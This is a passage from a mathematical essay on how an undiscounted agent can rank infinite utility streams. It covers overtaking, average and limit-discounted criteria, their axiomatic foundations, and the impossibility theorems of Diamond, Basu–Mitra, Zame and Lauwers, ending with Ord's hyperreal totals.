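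When c = 1, the discounted advantage of u is 2/(1 + γ) − 1, or (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999. It approaches zero as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, so every discounting agent chooses u. Both choices are 1-optimal, but only u is Blackwell optimal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is 1-optimal, but as this case shows, the converse is false. Blackwell proved that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. He called 1-optimality "near optimality", and other authors call it 0-discount optimality (after the discount rate, which is zero when γ = 1) or bias optimality.

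Some problems require a discount factor closer to 1 than others. With c = 1.01, an agent switches from u to v once γ exceeds about 0.980. With c = 1.001, it switches only once γ exceeds about 0.998. As c falls towards 1, the switching point rises towards 1, so no single discount factor below 1 leads to Blackwell-optimal choices in every process.

### Five axioms

Average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion give sensible answers in examples. Jonsson looks for a better reason to choose either, starting from five conditions on how an agent ranks bounded streams, whose utilities stay within fixed limits. The ranking must be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked.

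1. Strong Pareto: a stream that is better at some step and worse at none is better.
2. Finite anonymity: swapping the utilities of two steps leaves a stream equally good.
3. Agreement with finite horizons: replace everything after step n with zeros in both streams. If u is then better than v for every n from some point on, the full stream u is at least as good as v.
4. Stationarity: putting the same first step in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
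5. Additivity: adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison does not change the ranking.

Finite anonymity states the assumption that γ = 1 as an axiom. Jonsson starts from it for an undiscounted agent without arguing that a rational agent must accept it. Additivity implies that only the difference between two streams matters in comparing them. Overtaking, average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion satisfy all five axioms, but the average criterion violates strong Pareto.

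Three of these axioms are enough for the long-run argument. Finite anonymity implies that a single unit at step 5 is as good as one at step 0. Additivity lets us add any other stream to both sides, so moving a unit from one step to another leaves a stream equally good. In the stream (−100, 1, 1, 1, ...), we can therefore move the units at steps 1 to 101 to step 0. The result has 1 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 101, and 1 at every step after that. It is better than getting nothing at every step, by strong Pareto. The same reasoning works for any finite loss and any lasting gain, and it uses no limits. An agent with transitive preferences that refuses such a trade must violate strong Pareto, finite anonymity or additivity.

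The general fact behind this reasoning is that if two streams differ at only finitely many steps, the sum of the differences determines their ranking under the three axioms. Jonsson and Voorneveld use this fact and credit it to Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra.

### From the axioms to average overtaking

Jonsson's first theorem concerns stationary policies, in which the agent's action depends only on the current state, not the date. Suppose a process has finitely many states and actions, and a ranking satisfies the five axioms. If a stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy under that ranking, it is also optimal among stationary policies under average overtaking.

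To see why, suppose the agent ranks u at least as high as v, which is (c, u). By stationarity, putting another c in front of both preserves the ranking, so (c, u) is at least as good as (c, c, u). By transitivity, u is at least as good as (c, c, u). These two streams differ only in their first two steps, where u gives 2 and 0 and (c, c, u) gives c and c. So 2 must be at least 2c, which means c is at most 1. If the agent instead ranks v at least as high as u, the same argument with the rankings reversed shows that c must be at least 1. No ranking that satisfies the axioms can therefore favor u when c is above 1, or v when c is below 1.

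Jonsson covers all stationary policies by noting that, in a finite process, each produces a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite total. The streams therefore have long-run averages. If the averages of u and v differ, the axioms require the agent to prefer the stream with the higher average. Average overtaking gives the same ranking, because that stream's lead grows without limit.

If the averages are equal, the leads stay within fixed limits and have a long-run average of their own. We can then treat the leads as a stream D = (D₀, D₁, D₂, ...). Each lead differs from the one before by uₜ − vₜ, which means that

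u − v = D − (0, D)

By additivity, u is at least as good as v exactly when D is at least as good as (0, D). The second comparison is between a stream and its delayed copy, as in the example, but with 0 in place of c. By the earlier reasoning, it holds only if the average lead, which is the average of D, is at least 0. This is the condition for average overtaking. The third axiom extends the reasoning to leads that approach a repeating pattern without reaching it.

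The theorem shows which policies can be optimal, but it does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Overtaking satisfies all five axioms and still has no optimal policy when c lies between 0 and 2. Jonsson therefore adds two conditions. The ranking must compare every pair of streams that stationary policies produce, and it must be continuous. Continuity implies, for example, that if u is at least as good as v with every positive bonus at the first step, however small, then u is also at least as good without a bonus. Under these conditions, the ranking must match average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies produce, and an optimal stationary policy exists. Requiring the ranking to compare every pair of bounded streams would be too strong, because nobody can explicitly define such a ranking that also satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

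### The price of a delay

Jonsson and Voorneveld reach the limit-discounted criterion from an axiom about delay, which they call the compensation principle. If a stream u has a long-run average ū, then

(ū, u) is as good as u

A one-step delay is acceptable if the agent receives the stream's average utility while it waits. For (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), that average is 1. If the agent receives nothing while it waits, the delay lowers the value of a constant stream of 1s by 1 and the value of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) by ½.

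Together with strong Pareto and additivity, the principle implies the limit-discounted ranking for any two streams whose difference either has a finite total or eventually repeats. Jonsson later extended this result to all streams that stationary policies produce in finite processes, where average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion agree.

For repeating streams, the argument with (c, c, u) already shows that if any compensation makes the agent indifferent to the delay, it must be the average. The principle adds only that such a compensation exists, so it does not assume the answer to the example. For an agent that uses overtaking, no such compensation exists. The agent can rank the two cycles when c is 0 or less, or 2 or more, but not when c is between 0 and 2.

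Some economists who write about fairness between generations object to any penalty for delay in such cases. They regard (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) as equally good, since every other generation gets 1 in both. Jonsson and Voorneveld point out that this view conflicts with either strong Pareto or stationarity. If the two streams are equally good, stationarity implies that they remain so after a 0 is put in front of each, so (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). By transitivity, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is then as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). But these two streams differ only at step 0, where the first has 1 and the second has 0, so strong Pareto ranks the first higher.

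The limit-discounted criterion never reverses an overtaking ranking, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. Suppose an agent gets 1 at every step that is a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) and nothing at other steps. The payments become so rare that their long-run average is zero, so the limit-discounted criterion ranks this stream equal to the same stream delayed by one step. Overtaking ranks the original stream higher, because its lead in total utility returns to 1 at each of its payments and never becomes negative.

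### Outside finite processes

These results apply to processes with finitely many states, bounded utilities and policies that ignore the date. Outside that setting, average overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion can disagree about which pairs they can rank. To see how they are related, write Cₙ for the average of the first n leads. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that the discounted sum of the differences equals

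(1 − γ)² × (C₁ + 2γC₂ + 3γ²C₃ + ...)

The weights in this formula add up to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of the Cₙ. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed number of early terms goes to 0, so the sum cannot end up below the lower limit of the Cₙ. So if u is at least as good as v under average overtaking, it is also at least as good under the limit-discounted criterion. The converse can fail because the weighted average smooths out some of the movement in the Cₙ.

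Jonsson and Voorneveld take an example from work by Christopher Bishop, Eugene Feinberg and Junyu Zhang. In it, a stream's partial sum is 0 during steps 2–3, 6–11, 24–47, 120–239 and so on, and 1 during the increasingly long gaps between these runs. The average of its partial sums keeps moving between about ½ and 1, while its discounted sum moves only between about ¾ and 1 as the discount factor approaches 1. The limit-discounted criterion ranks this stream above a single utility of 0.6 at the start, but average overtaking cannot rank the two. If the single utility is 0.8, neither criterion can rank them.

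A stationary policy in a finite process cannot produce such a stream, because it would have to keep track of ever longer runs. A policy that depends on the date can, and so can a process with infinitely many states. An agent that keeps accumulating resources or knowledge may never return to an earlier state, so the restriction to finite processes matters for such an agent. If its utility also grows without bound, even the five axioms no longer apply as Jonsson states them.

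Models of economic growth usually have infinitely many states, since capital can take any value in a range, and overtaking sometimes works well there. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta find the best undiscounted plan for each finite horizon, with no capital left over at the end, and then let the horizon grow. They show that under two conditions the plans approach one that is optimal for the endless problem. But their version of overtaking compares partial sums by ratio instead of difference, which makes the result weaker. The partial sums of (−1, −1, −1, ...) and (−101, −1, −1, ...) always differ by 100, yet their ratio approaches 1, so the ratio test treats these streams as equally good, as the average criterion does.

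### Axioms for the long-run average

The average criterion has a serious weakness in its indifference to one-off gains, but it also has axiomatic support. In *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, Li and Wakker (2024) start from streams of outcomes, such as meals or incomes, and work out the utilities from the agent's preferences. They begin with streams that repeat a finite block forever. On these, an agent maximises average utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

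- It can rank every pair, and its ranking is transitive.
- The order of outcomes within the repeated block does not matter.
- If two blocks of equal length have the same outcome in the same position, replacing it with another outcome in both blocks does not change the ranking.
- Enough repetitions of an advantage can outweigh any given disadvantage within the block.

Repeating streams also let us measure utility. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a middling outcome at every step and an endlessly repeated block of three good outcomes and one bad one. If the good outcome has utility 1 and the bad one 0, the middling outcome must have utility ¾. Because such blocks can represent any fraction, Li and Wakker do not need the continuity assumption that earlier derivations relied on.

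On repeating streams, the average criterion satisfies strong Pareto, because an improvement anywhere in the repeating block recurs forever. One-off gains arise only in streams that don't repeat, for which Li and Wakker add three conditions. Two of these exclude streams whose running averages are unbounded or never settle. The third allows a strict preference between two streams only if two repeating streams, one better than the other, fit between them, and still fit when the agent compares only long enough opening stretches. For example, the average of the first n steps is 1/n for (1, 0, 0, ...) and 0 for (0, 0, 0, ...), and no repeating stream with a positive average stays below 1/n as n grows. The condition therefore forbids the agent to prefer a single unit to nothing. The axioms support ignoring one-off gains only because this condition requires it, and someone who cares about such gains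 has an obvious reason to reject the condition.

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, works directly with utilities and explicitly replaces strong Pareto with uniform Pareto, which requires only that a stream rank higher if it is better by at least some fixed amount at every step. In return, the ranking can compare every pair in its domain and can be continuous, meaning that small changes in utility across all steps do not cause sudden jumps. The limit-discounted criterion lacks this continuity. It ranks a constant stream of ε above (1, 0, 0, ...) for every positive ε, but below it at ε = 0.

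For bounded streams that have a long-run average, Nakamura proves that two sets of axioms each lead only to the average criterion. Both sets include uniform Pareto and continuity. The first adds finite anonymity, additivity for changes at a single step, and a condition for extending comparisons of finite stretches to endless streams. Under this condition, every step after the first T in each stream is replaced with the average of that stream's first T steps. If u is then at least as good as v for every large enough T, the original u must be at least as good as the original v. The second set requires anonymity and additivity only for repeating streams, and extends finite stretches by repeating the first T steps forever.

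Nakamura concedes that filling in the future with an average is open to criticism. The step does not by itself imply the average criterion, since ranking streams by their lowest or highest utility is also consistent with the step. But it favors rankings based on the long run, and an agent that cares about a one-off loss might reasonably fill in the same future for both streams instead.

Some bounded streams have no long-run average. Suppose an agent gets 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average keeps moving between about ⅓ and ⅔. Nakamura shows that if we strengthen the first set of axioms to full additivity, the stream's value must lie between the lower and upper limits of its running average. For this stream, those limits are ⅓ and ⅔, and the axioms do not determine which value in that range is correct.

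### When patient policies approach the best average

The average criterion has a close connection with discounting. For a bounded stream with a long-run average, Nakamura recalls a result that Georg Frobenius proved in 1880:

(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗuₜ approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1

One-off gains disappear as γ approaches 1 because they are multiplied by 1 − γ. A single gain of 100 at the start contributes 100(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. The limit-discounted criterion leaves out this factor, so the gain keeps its full size.

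In a finite process, very patient agents maximise the long-run average. A Blackwell-optimal stationary policy has at least as high a discounted sum as any other stationary policy for every γ close enough to 1. Multiplying both sums by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 shows that its long-run average is also at least as high. The reverse does not hold, since both actions in the two-cycle example maximise the average, but a patient agent may strictly prefer one of them.

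With infinitely many states, the limit of optimal policies as γ approaches 1 can be a very bad policy. In a variant of Lattimore and Hutter's waiting problem, an agent gets nothing while it waits, then receives a fixed reward at every step after it settles. The reward is ½ if it settles immediately, ⅔ if it waits one step, ¾ if it waits two, and so on. For any γ below 1, the optimal policy eventually settles, after about 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 100 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, waiting becomes optimal after any given number of steps, so the limiting policy waits forever and has an average reward of zero.

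Nishimura and Stachurski (2006), in *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes*, study a condition that rules out such failures. Write V_γ(x) for the best discounted total that an agent can expect from state x. Prajit Dutta had shown in 1991 that, for a standard class of problems, any limit of discounted-optimal policies maximises the long-run average if there is a reference state x′ for which

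m(x) ≤ V_γ(x) − V_γ(x′) ≤ M for every state x and every γ

Here M is a fixed number, and m(x) may depend on the state but not on γ. The condition requires that the advantage or disadvantage of starting in a particular state not grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The waiting problem violates this condition. An agent that has already settled for ½ loses almost ½ per step compared with one that can still wait, and as patience increases, more steps matter, so the total loss grows without limit.

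To check the condition, Nishimura and Stachurski imagine two copies of the agent that follow the same optimal policy from different states, with independent randomness. The copy that started in the better state may later reach a state no better than the other's current state. If the absolute value of utility per step never exceeds R, the better start is worth at most 2R times the expected number of steps until this happens. For example, if R is 1 and the expected time is at most 50 steps for every γ, the advantage is at most 100, however patient the agent is.

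This works when chance can reverse an early advantage. Suppose higher states are always better. Suppose also that, within any 10 steps, a process in even the lowest state has at least a 20% chance of rising to some middle level or above, and one in the highest state has at least a 20% chance of falling to that level or below. Two independent copies of the process then have at least a 4% chance of changing places in each block of 10 steps, so the expected wait is at most 250 steps.

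Nishimura and Stachurski apply the method to a growth model in which random shocks affect output. More patient agents save more at every level of income, so their policies have a limit as γ approaches 1. If utility is bounded, and output is bounded for any given shock, the limiting policy maximises long-run average utility. If utility has no upper bound, as economists commonly assume, Dutta's condition always fails in this model, because an agent with enough income can get an arbitrarily large utility in a single step. The limiting policy may still maximise the average, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an agent chooses once between a state that gives a utility of 1 at every step and one that gives 0 at every step. The gap in value, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the condition fails, yet every discounting agent chooses the state with the higher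 average.

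## What equal treatment of all times rules out

Each of the undiscounted criteria has a gap. Overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion cannot rank some pairs of streams, and the average criterion ignores one-off gains. Theorems dating from 1965 onward show that no formula can close these gaps. Any criterion that treats all steps equally and responds to an improvement at any of them either leaves some pairs unranked or cannot be written down.

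### Finite and infinite rearrangements

By repeating the swaps that finite anonymity allows, we can rearrange any finite number of steps. It may seem that an agent with truly equal weights should be indifferent to every rearrangement, even one that moves infinitely many steps. But consider

u = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

v = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

These streams differ only at step 0, where u is better, so strong Pareto ranks u higher. Yet v is a rearrangement of u. Each 1 in u moves two steps later, from step 0 to step 2, from step 2 to step 4 and so on. The 0 at step 1 moves to step 0, and every later 0 moves two steps earlier, from step 3 to step 1, from step 5 to step 3 and so on. An agent that is indifferent to all rearrangements must therefore regard u and v as equally good, which violates strong Pareto.

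A finite rearrangement cannot produce this conflict. It changes nothing after some step T and keeps the total up to T the same. If the rearranged stream were better at some step and worse at none, its total up to T would be larger.

We might try to keep full indifference to rearrangement by weakening strong Pareto. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives an example from Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel that closes off this option:

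x = (1, 1½, ⅓, 1¾, ⅕, 1⅚, ...)

y = (1½, 1¾, 1, 1⅚, ⅓, 1⅞, ...)

Both streams contain the same utilities, each exactly once, but y is better at every step. Full indifference to rearrangement therefore conflicts even with weak Pareto, which requires preferring one stream to another only when it is better at every step. A stream that repeats ninety-nine 1s and a 0 is also a rearrangement of one that repeats a single 1 and ninety-nine 0s, so an agent that is indifferent to all rearrangements cannot prefer being well off 99% of the time to being well off 1% of the time.

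Fixed-step anonymity is an intermediate condition that allows rearrangements within consecutive blocks of a fixed length, so it makes (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). It is compatible with strong Pareto, but the two together conflict with stationarity, for the reason Jonsson and Voorneveld gave in their reply to economists who reject any penalty for delay. The impossibility theorems require only finite anonymity, so they also apply to an agent that accepts any stronger version.

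### Diamond's theorem and sudden jumps

The economist Peter Diamond published the first of these theorems in 1965 and credited it to Menahem Yaari. By this theorem, no complete, transitive and continuous ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

Continuity again rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Suppose a sequence of streams approaches u, meaning that the largest gap between each stream and u at any time step shrinks to zero along the sequence. If every stream in the sequence is at least as good as v, then u must be at least as good as v. The same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least".

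If an agent also satisfies additivity, the long-run argument itself creates the conflict. The agent must prefer a constant stream of ε to (1, 0, 0, ...) for every positive ε, however small, but reverse that preference when ε is zero, as happens under the limit-discounted criterion.

The problem remains even if we give up additivity. Diamond's theorem shows that no complete ranking can treat steps equally, satisfy strong Pareto, and be continuous in this sense.

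An agent might accept such jumps. Continuity is a technical condition, and whether a ranking meets it depends on how we measure the distance between streams. Researchers therefore went on to study what happens without continuity.

### Too many streams for the real line

A utility function, in the usual sense, assigns each stream a real number and gives better streams higher numbers. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no such function can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if every step's utility is either 0 or 1. Their theorem does not assume continuity. It implies Diamond's theorem, because a real-valued function can represent any complete and continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto.

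Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, credits Lauwers with a related result that shows the idea in a simpler setting. This setting includes only streams of the form (a, v, v, v, ...), where a is the first utility and v is the utility at every later step. An agent that accepts the long-run argument prefers the stream with the higher v, whatever the first utilities are. If both streams have the same v, strong Pareto requires the agent to prefer the one with the higher a.

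Suppose a real-valued function W represents these preferences. Each v between 0 and 1 then gives an interval on the real line from W(0, v, v, ...) to W(1, v, v, ...). Each interval has positive length because the agent values the extra unit at step 0. No two intervals overlap, because if v′ is higher than v, then (0, v′, v′, ...) is better than (1, v, v, ...), so the whole interval for v′ lies above the interval for v.

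We now have a separate interval for every real number between 0 and 1. Every interval contains a fraction, and these intervals do not overlap, so each real number would have its own fraction. But we can list all the fractions one after another, while Georg Cantor proved that no list can include all the real numbers between 0 and 1. W therefore cannot exist, and an agent that accepts every long-run trade and still cares about one-off gains is not maximising any real-valued utility function.

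Basu and Mitra reach the same kind of contradiction without assuming that the agent accepts long-run trades. Their proof, in outline, is as follows.

1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each step.
2. For each real number z between 0 and 1, let a(z) be the stream with 1 at every step whose fraction is below z, and 0 at all other steps.
3. Let b(z) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. By strong Pareto, b(z) is better than a(z), so the interval from W(a(z)) to W(b(z)) has a positive length.
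4. If t is greater than z, show that a(t) is better than b(z). The intervals for z and t then cannot overlap.

The last step of the argument holds because a(t) has a 1 wherever a(z) does and infinitely many more, since infinitely many fractions lie between z and t, while b(z) has only one more 1 than a(z). If a(t) has a 0 where b(z) has its extra 1, we can move that 1 to a step where a(t) has a 1 and a(z) has a 0. By finite anonymity, this swap does not affect how good b(z) is. After the swap, a(t) is worse than b(z) at no step and better at infinitely many.

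The table shows the first nine steps for z = 0.3 and t = 0.4.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | ½ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ¼ | ¾ | ⅕ | ⅖ | ⅗ | ⅘ |
| a(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b(0.3) after swapping steps 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a(0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

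The last two rows agree this far, but a(0.4) has a further 1 at the step for ⅜, and infinitely many more after that.

The proof depends on improvements at infinitely many steps. Basu and Mitra later found a real-valued function that satisfies finite anonymity and rises whenever a stream improves at a single step. They group together streams that differ at only finitely many steps, pick one stream from each group as a reference, and score the others by their total difference from it. These scores rank streams sensibly within a group, but scores in different groups are unrelated, so one stream can score lower than another even though it is better at every step.

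The overtaking criterion leaves some pairs of utility streams unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no real-valued function can fill these gaps while preserving the rankings the criterion does give.

### Rankings that exist but that nobody can write down

An agent can do without a utility function if it can still compare every pair of streams. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete, transitive rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He began with the comparisons that the two axioms force. If some finite rearrangement of v is nowhere better than u, then u is at least as good as v. These comparisons leave most pairs unranked. For example, they don't settle whether to give up 100 to get 1 more per step, because rearranging steps cannot remove the loss of 100.

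Svensson then used Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one without reversing its strict preferences. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, by which every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if we have no rule for picking. Svensson's proof therefore shows that a complete ranking exists but not how it ranks a given pair.

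The long-run argument fails under some of these complete rankings. One rule that satisfies both axioms compares two streams over the first T steps by their worst utilities, then by their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. It ranks one stream higher if this comparison favors that stream for every T from some point on. For every T, the worst utility is −100 in (−100, 1, 1, ...) and 0 in (0, 0, 0, ...), so this rule and any completion of it rank (0, 0, 0, ...) higher. Equal treatment and strong Pareto therefore do not imply the long-run conclusion without additivity.

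Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could construct a complete ranking without the axiom of choice or something like it. Zame confirmed this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). He wrote mainly about fairness between generations but pointed out that the same axioms describe a perfectly patient agent, so his results apply to both.

His proof uses probability. Suppose we choose two streams at random by tossing a fair coin for every step, with heads giving a utility of 1 and tails a utility of 0. We can then ask how likely it is that a given ranking favors the first stream. Mathematicians call the ranking measurable if this question has an answer. Zame shows that no complete ranking with our two axioms is measurable:

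1. Finite swaps do not affect which stream is better. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, an event that finite reorderings of identical, independent draws cannot affect has a probability of either 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, the first stream is as likely to be better as the second. These probabilities cannot both be 1, so they are both 0, and two random streams are equally good with probability 1.
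3. There must then be some stream x that is as good as almost every other stream.
4. Take all the streams that are as good as x and reverse the first coin toss in each. By strong Pareto, each one becomes better or worse, so none of the altered streams is as good as x.
5. Reversing a fair coin toss does not change any probabilities, so the altered streams also have a total probability of 1. But the original and altered sets have no stream in common, so their probabilities cannot both be 1.

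In 1970, Robert Solovay showed that if we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker version, the ordinary axioms of set theory are consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable. His result also needs one further assumption about very large sets. The weaker version of choice is enough for almost all of classical analysis and formal economics, but Zame concludes that the axioms with this weaker version cannot prove that a complete ranking of this kind exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it is complete and satisfies the two conditions.

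Zame also claimed that any ranking that is neutral between finite swaps must fail to rank almost all pairs strictly. Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this in their correction to Zame's paper, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They slightly change Svensson's construction to obtain a complete ranking that strictly ranks almost every pair. The error does not affect Zame's other theorems, because their proofs use the claim only for measurable rankings, where it is true.

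The overtaking criterion also fails to rank some pairs of utility streams. Suppose separate fair coin tosses determine the utilities in two streams. With probability 1, the difference between their running totals goes arbitrarily far above and below zero again and again, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Neither stream stays ahead permanently, as the criterion requires.

### Ignoring one-off gains does not help enough

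Zame's result for streams of 0s and 1s assumes that improving a stream at a single step makes the agent strictly prefer it. An agent could drop that assumption, as the average criterion does, and still keep a weaker Pareto condition, which requires a strict preference only if a stream is better at infinitely many steps and worse at none. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) shows that even then, no complete ranking that satisfies this condition and finite anonymity can be constructed explicitly.

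Lauwers builds two streams of 0s and 1s from any infinite set of steps, which serve as switching times. Both streams have 0s before the first switching time. From then on, stream A starts with 1s and changes value at each later switching time, while stream B has the opposite value at every step. Lauwers then colors the set of switching times red if B is better than A, and blue otherwise.

If we delete the first switching time from a red set, the new stream A is the old B, and the new B is the old A without its first block of 1s. The old B was better than the old A, so the new A is better than the new B, and the smaller set is blue. With more careful deletions, Lauwers shows that every blue set also contains a red one. Every infinite set of switching times therefore has infinite subsets of both colors.

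Such a coloring gives a non-Ramsey set, and proving that one exists also requires more than the weaker choice axiom. The name refers to Frank Ramsey, who also called discounting indefensible. Lauwers cites Hermann Weyl's comparison of a nonconstructive proof to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is, and adds that nobody will ever find this one.

An agent that uses the average criterion has to ignore one-off gains. It also has to ignore an endless series of payments at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the payments become ever rarer.

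### What an undiscounted agent can keep

The table compares rules that give up different things. The third rule ranks each stream by the lower limit of its running average, which is ½ for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

| Rule | Finite anonymity | Strong Pareto | Complete | Explicit | Real-valued utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ below 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
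| Lower limit of the running average | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete ranking of Svensson's kind | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

If an agent weights all times equally and prefers any future that is improved at even one step, no real-valued utility function can represent its preferences. Its ranking must either leave some pairs of futures uncompared or be complete but impossible for anyone to specify. The agent can have both a utility function and an explicit complete ranking if it ignores some improvements.

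Lauwers thinks that policy debates should use only explicit criteria, and that Svensson's proof gives almost no information about how to order streams. He recommends accepting an incomplete ranking. The case against a nonconstructive ranking is at least as strong for a single agent, because the agent has to use the ranking to choose. Proving that a complete ranking exists does not help the agent choose between streams that the overtaking criterion leaves unranked.

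The impossibility theorems do not, however, rule out a utility function for a particular decision, where the agent may not need to rank all streams. A process with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many stationary policies that fix one action for each state. Average overtaking compares all of them, so we can number them from worst to best and use the numbers as a utility function for that problem.

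The trouble returns when one function has to cover many problems. The argument about (a, v, v, ...) used only streams with a first payment followed by a constant income. An agent that doesn't discount can rank these streams by two numbers, comparing v first and using a to break ties. But it cannot combine the two numbers into one real number that always gives the right order.

### Ord's infinite totals

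*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) keeps the assumption that every stream has a total but allows the total to be infinite. The plain sum has only one positive infinite value, so Ord replaces the real numbers with the hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. The hyperreals include many infinite numbers, as well as infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any ordinary fraction.

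We can represent each hyperreal number with an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence (5, 5, 5, ...) represents 5, and (1, 2, 3, ...) represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. We do arithmetic one entry at a time, so (2, 4, 6, ...) represents 2ω and (0, 1, 2, ...) represents ω − 1.

Different sequences can represent the same number. They do so if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its sequence is greater at a large set of positions. A free ultrafilter is a list of which sets count as large. It must follow four rules:

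- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- For every set of positions, either the set or its complement is large, but not both.

Under these rules, ω is greater than every real number. It is greater than 1,000, for example, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... exceeds 1,000 at all but finitely many positions.

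Ord then defines an endless sum as the sum up to ω. In practice, this means writing down the total of the first step, the first two steps, the first three steps and so on, and treating that sequence as a hyperreal number:

1 + 1 + 1 + ... = (1, 2, 3, ...) = ω

2 + 2 + 2 + ... = (2, 4, 6, ...) = 2ω

1 + 2 + 3 + ... = (1, 3, 6, ...) = ω(ω + 1)/2

Ord keeps the whole sequence of partial sums, so two infinite totals can still differ by a finite amount. This solves the plain sum's problem with gaining 1 more unit of utility per step.

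| Stream | Total of the first n steps | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | 0 |
| (−100, 1, 1, ...) | n − 101 | ω − 101 |
| (−1,000,000, 1, 1, ...) | n − 1,000,001 | ω − 1,000,001 |
| (1, 1, 1, ...) | n | ω |
| (−99, 2, 2, ...) | 2n − 101 | 2ω − 101 |

Giving up 100 units of utility for the gain raises the agent's total by ω − 101, whether it would otherwise get 0 or 1 at every step. Giving up a million is also worthwhile, but it leaves the total exactly 999,900 lower than giving up 100 does.

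Basu and Mitra's theorem does not apply to hyperreal totals, because it concerns only real-valued functions. For a stream (a, v, v, ...), the hyperreal total is vω − v + a. For a fixed v, the total covers an interval of length 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, and the intervals for two different values of v are infinitely far apart. The real line cannot contain a separate interval of this length for every v, but the hyperreal numbers can.

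Ord credits Marcus Pivato with an earlier rigorous treatment of this approach, in 2008, and says that he himself had suggested it to Nick Bostrom in 2004. Lauwers also used ultrafilters to construct complete rankings, by comparing two streams' partial sums and preferring the stream whose sum is higher at a large set of horizons.

### When the answer depends on the ultrafilter

The rules for large sets leave many sets undecided. For example, either the odd positions or the even positions must be large, but the rules do not determine which. Ord shows the effect with the sum

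1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... = (1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ...)

The partial sum is (n + 1)/2 at odd positions n and −n/2 at even positions. The total is therefore ω/2 + ½ if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and −ω/2 if it contains the set of even positions. Depending on the ultrafilter, an agent would regard this stream as infinitely better or worse than getting nothing.

Ord considers treating such totals as undefined, or choosing one ultrafilter and accepting whatever it implies. The second option gives every stream a definite total and makes the ranking complete, but nobody can fully specify the choice. He prefers to call a claim true if it holds for every ultrafilter, false if it holds for none, and indeterminate otherwise. It is then indeterminate whether 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is positive, but adding 7 to one of its terms definitely raises the total by 7, because it does so for every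 ultrafilter.

Hyperreal totals are still subject to the results of Zame and Lauwers, as Ord acknowledges. If we count only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, the ranking is exactly that of the stricter form of overtaking, where one stream's partial sum must stay above the other's, so it has the same gaps. If we pick one ultrafilter to fill them, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice that nobody can describe. Ord says that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants to order streams. Hyperreal totals add a measure of how much better one stream is than another.

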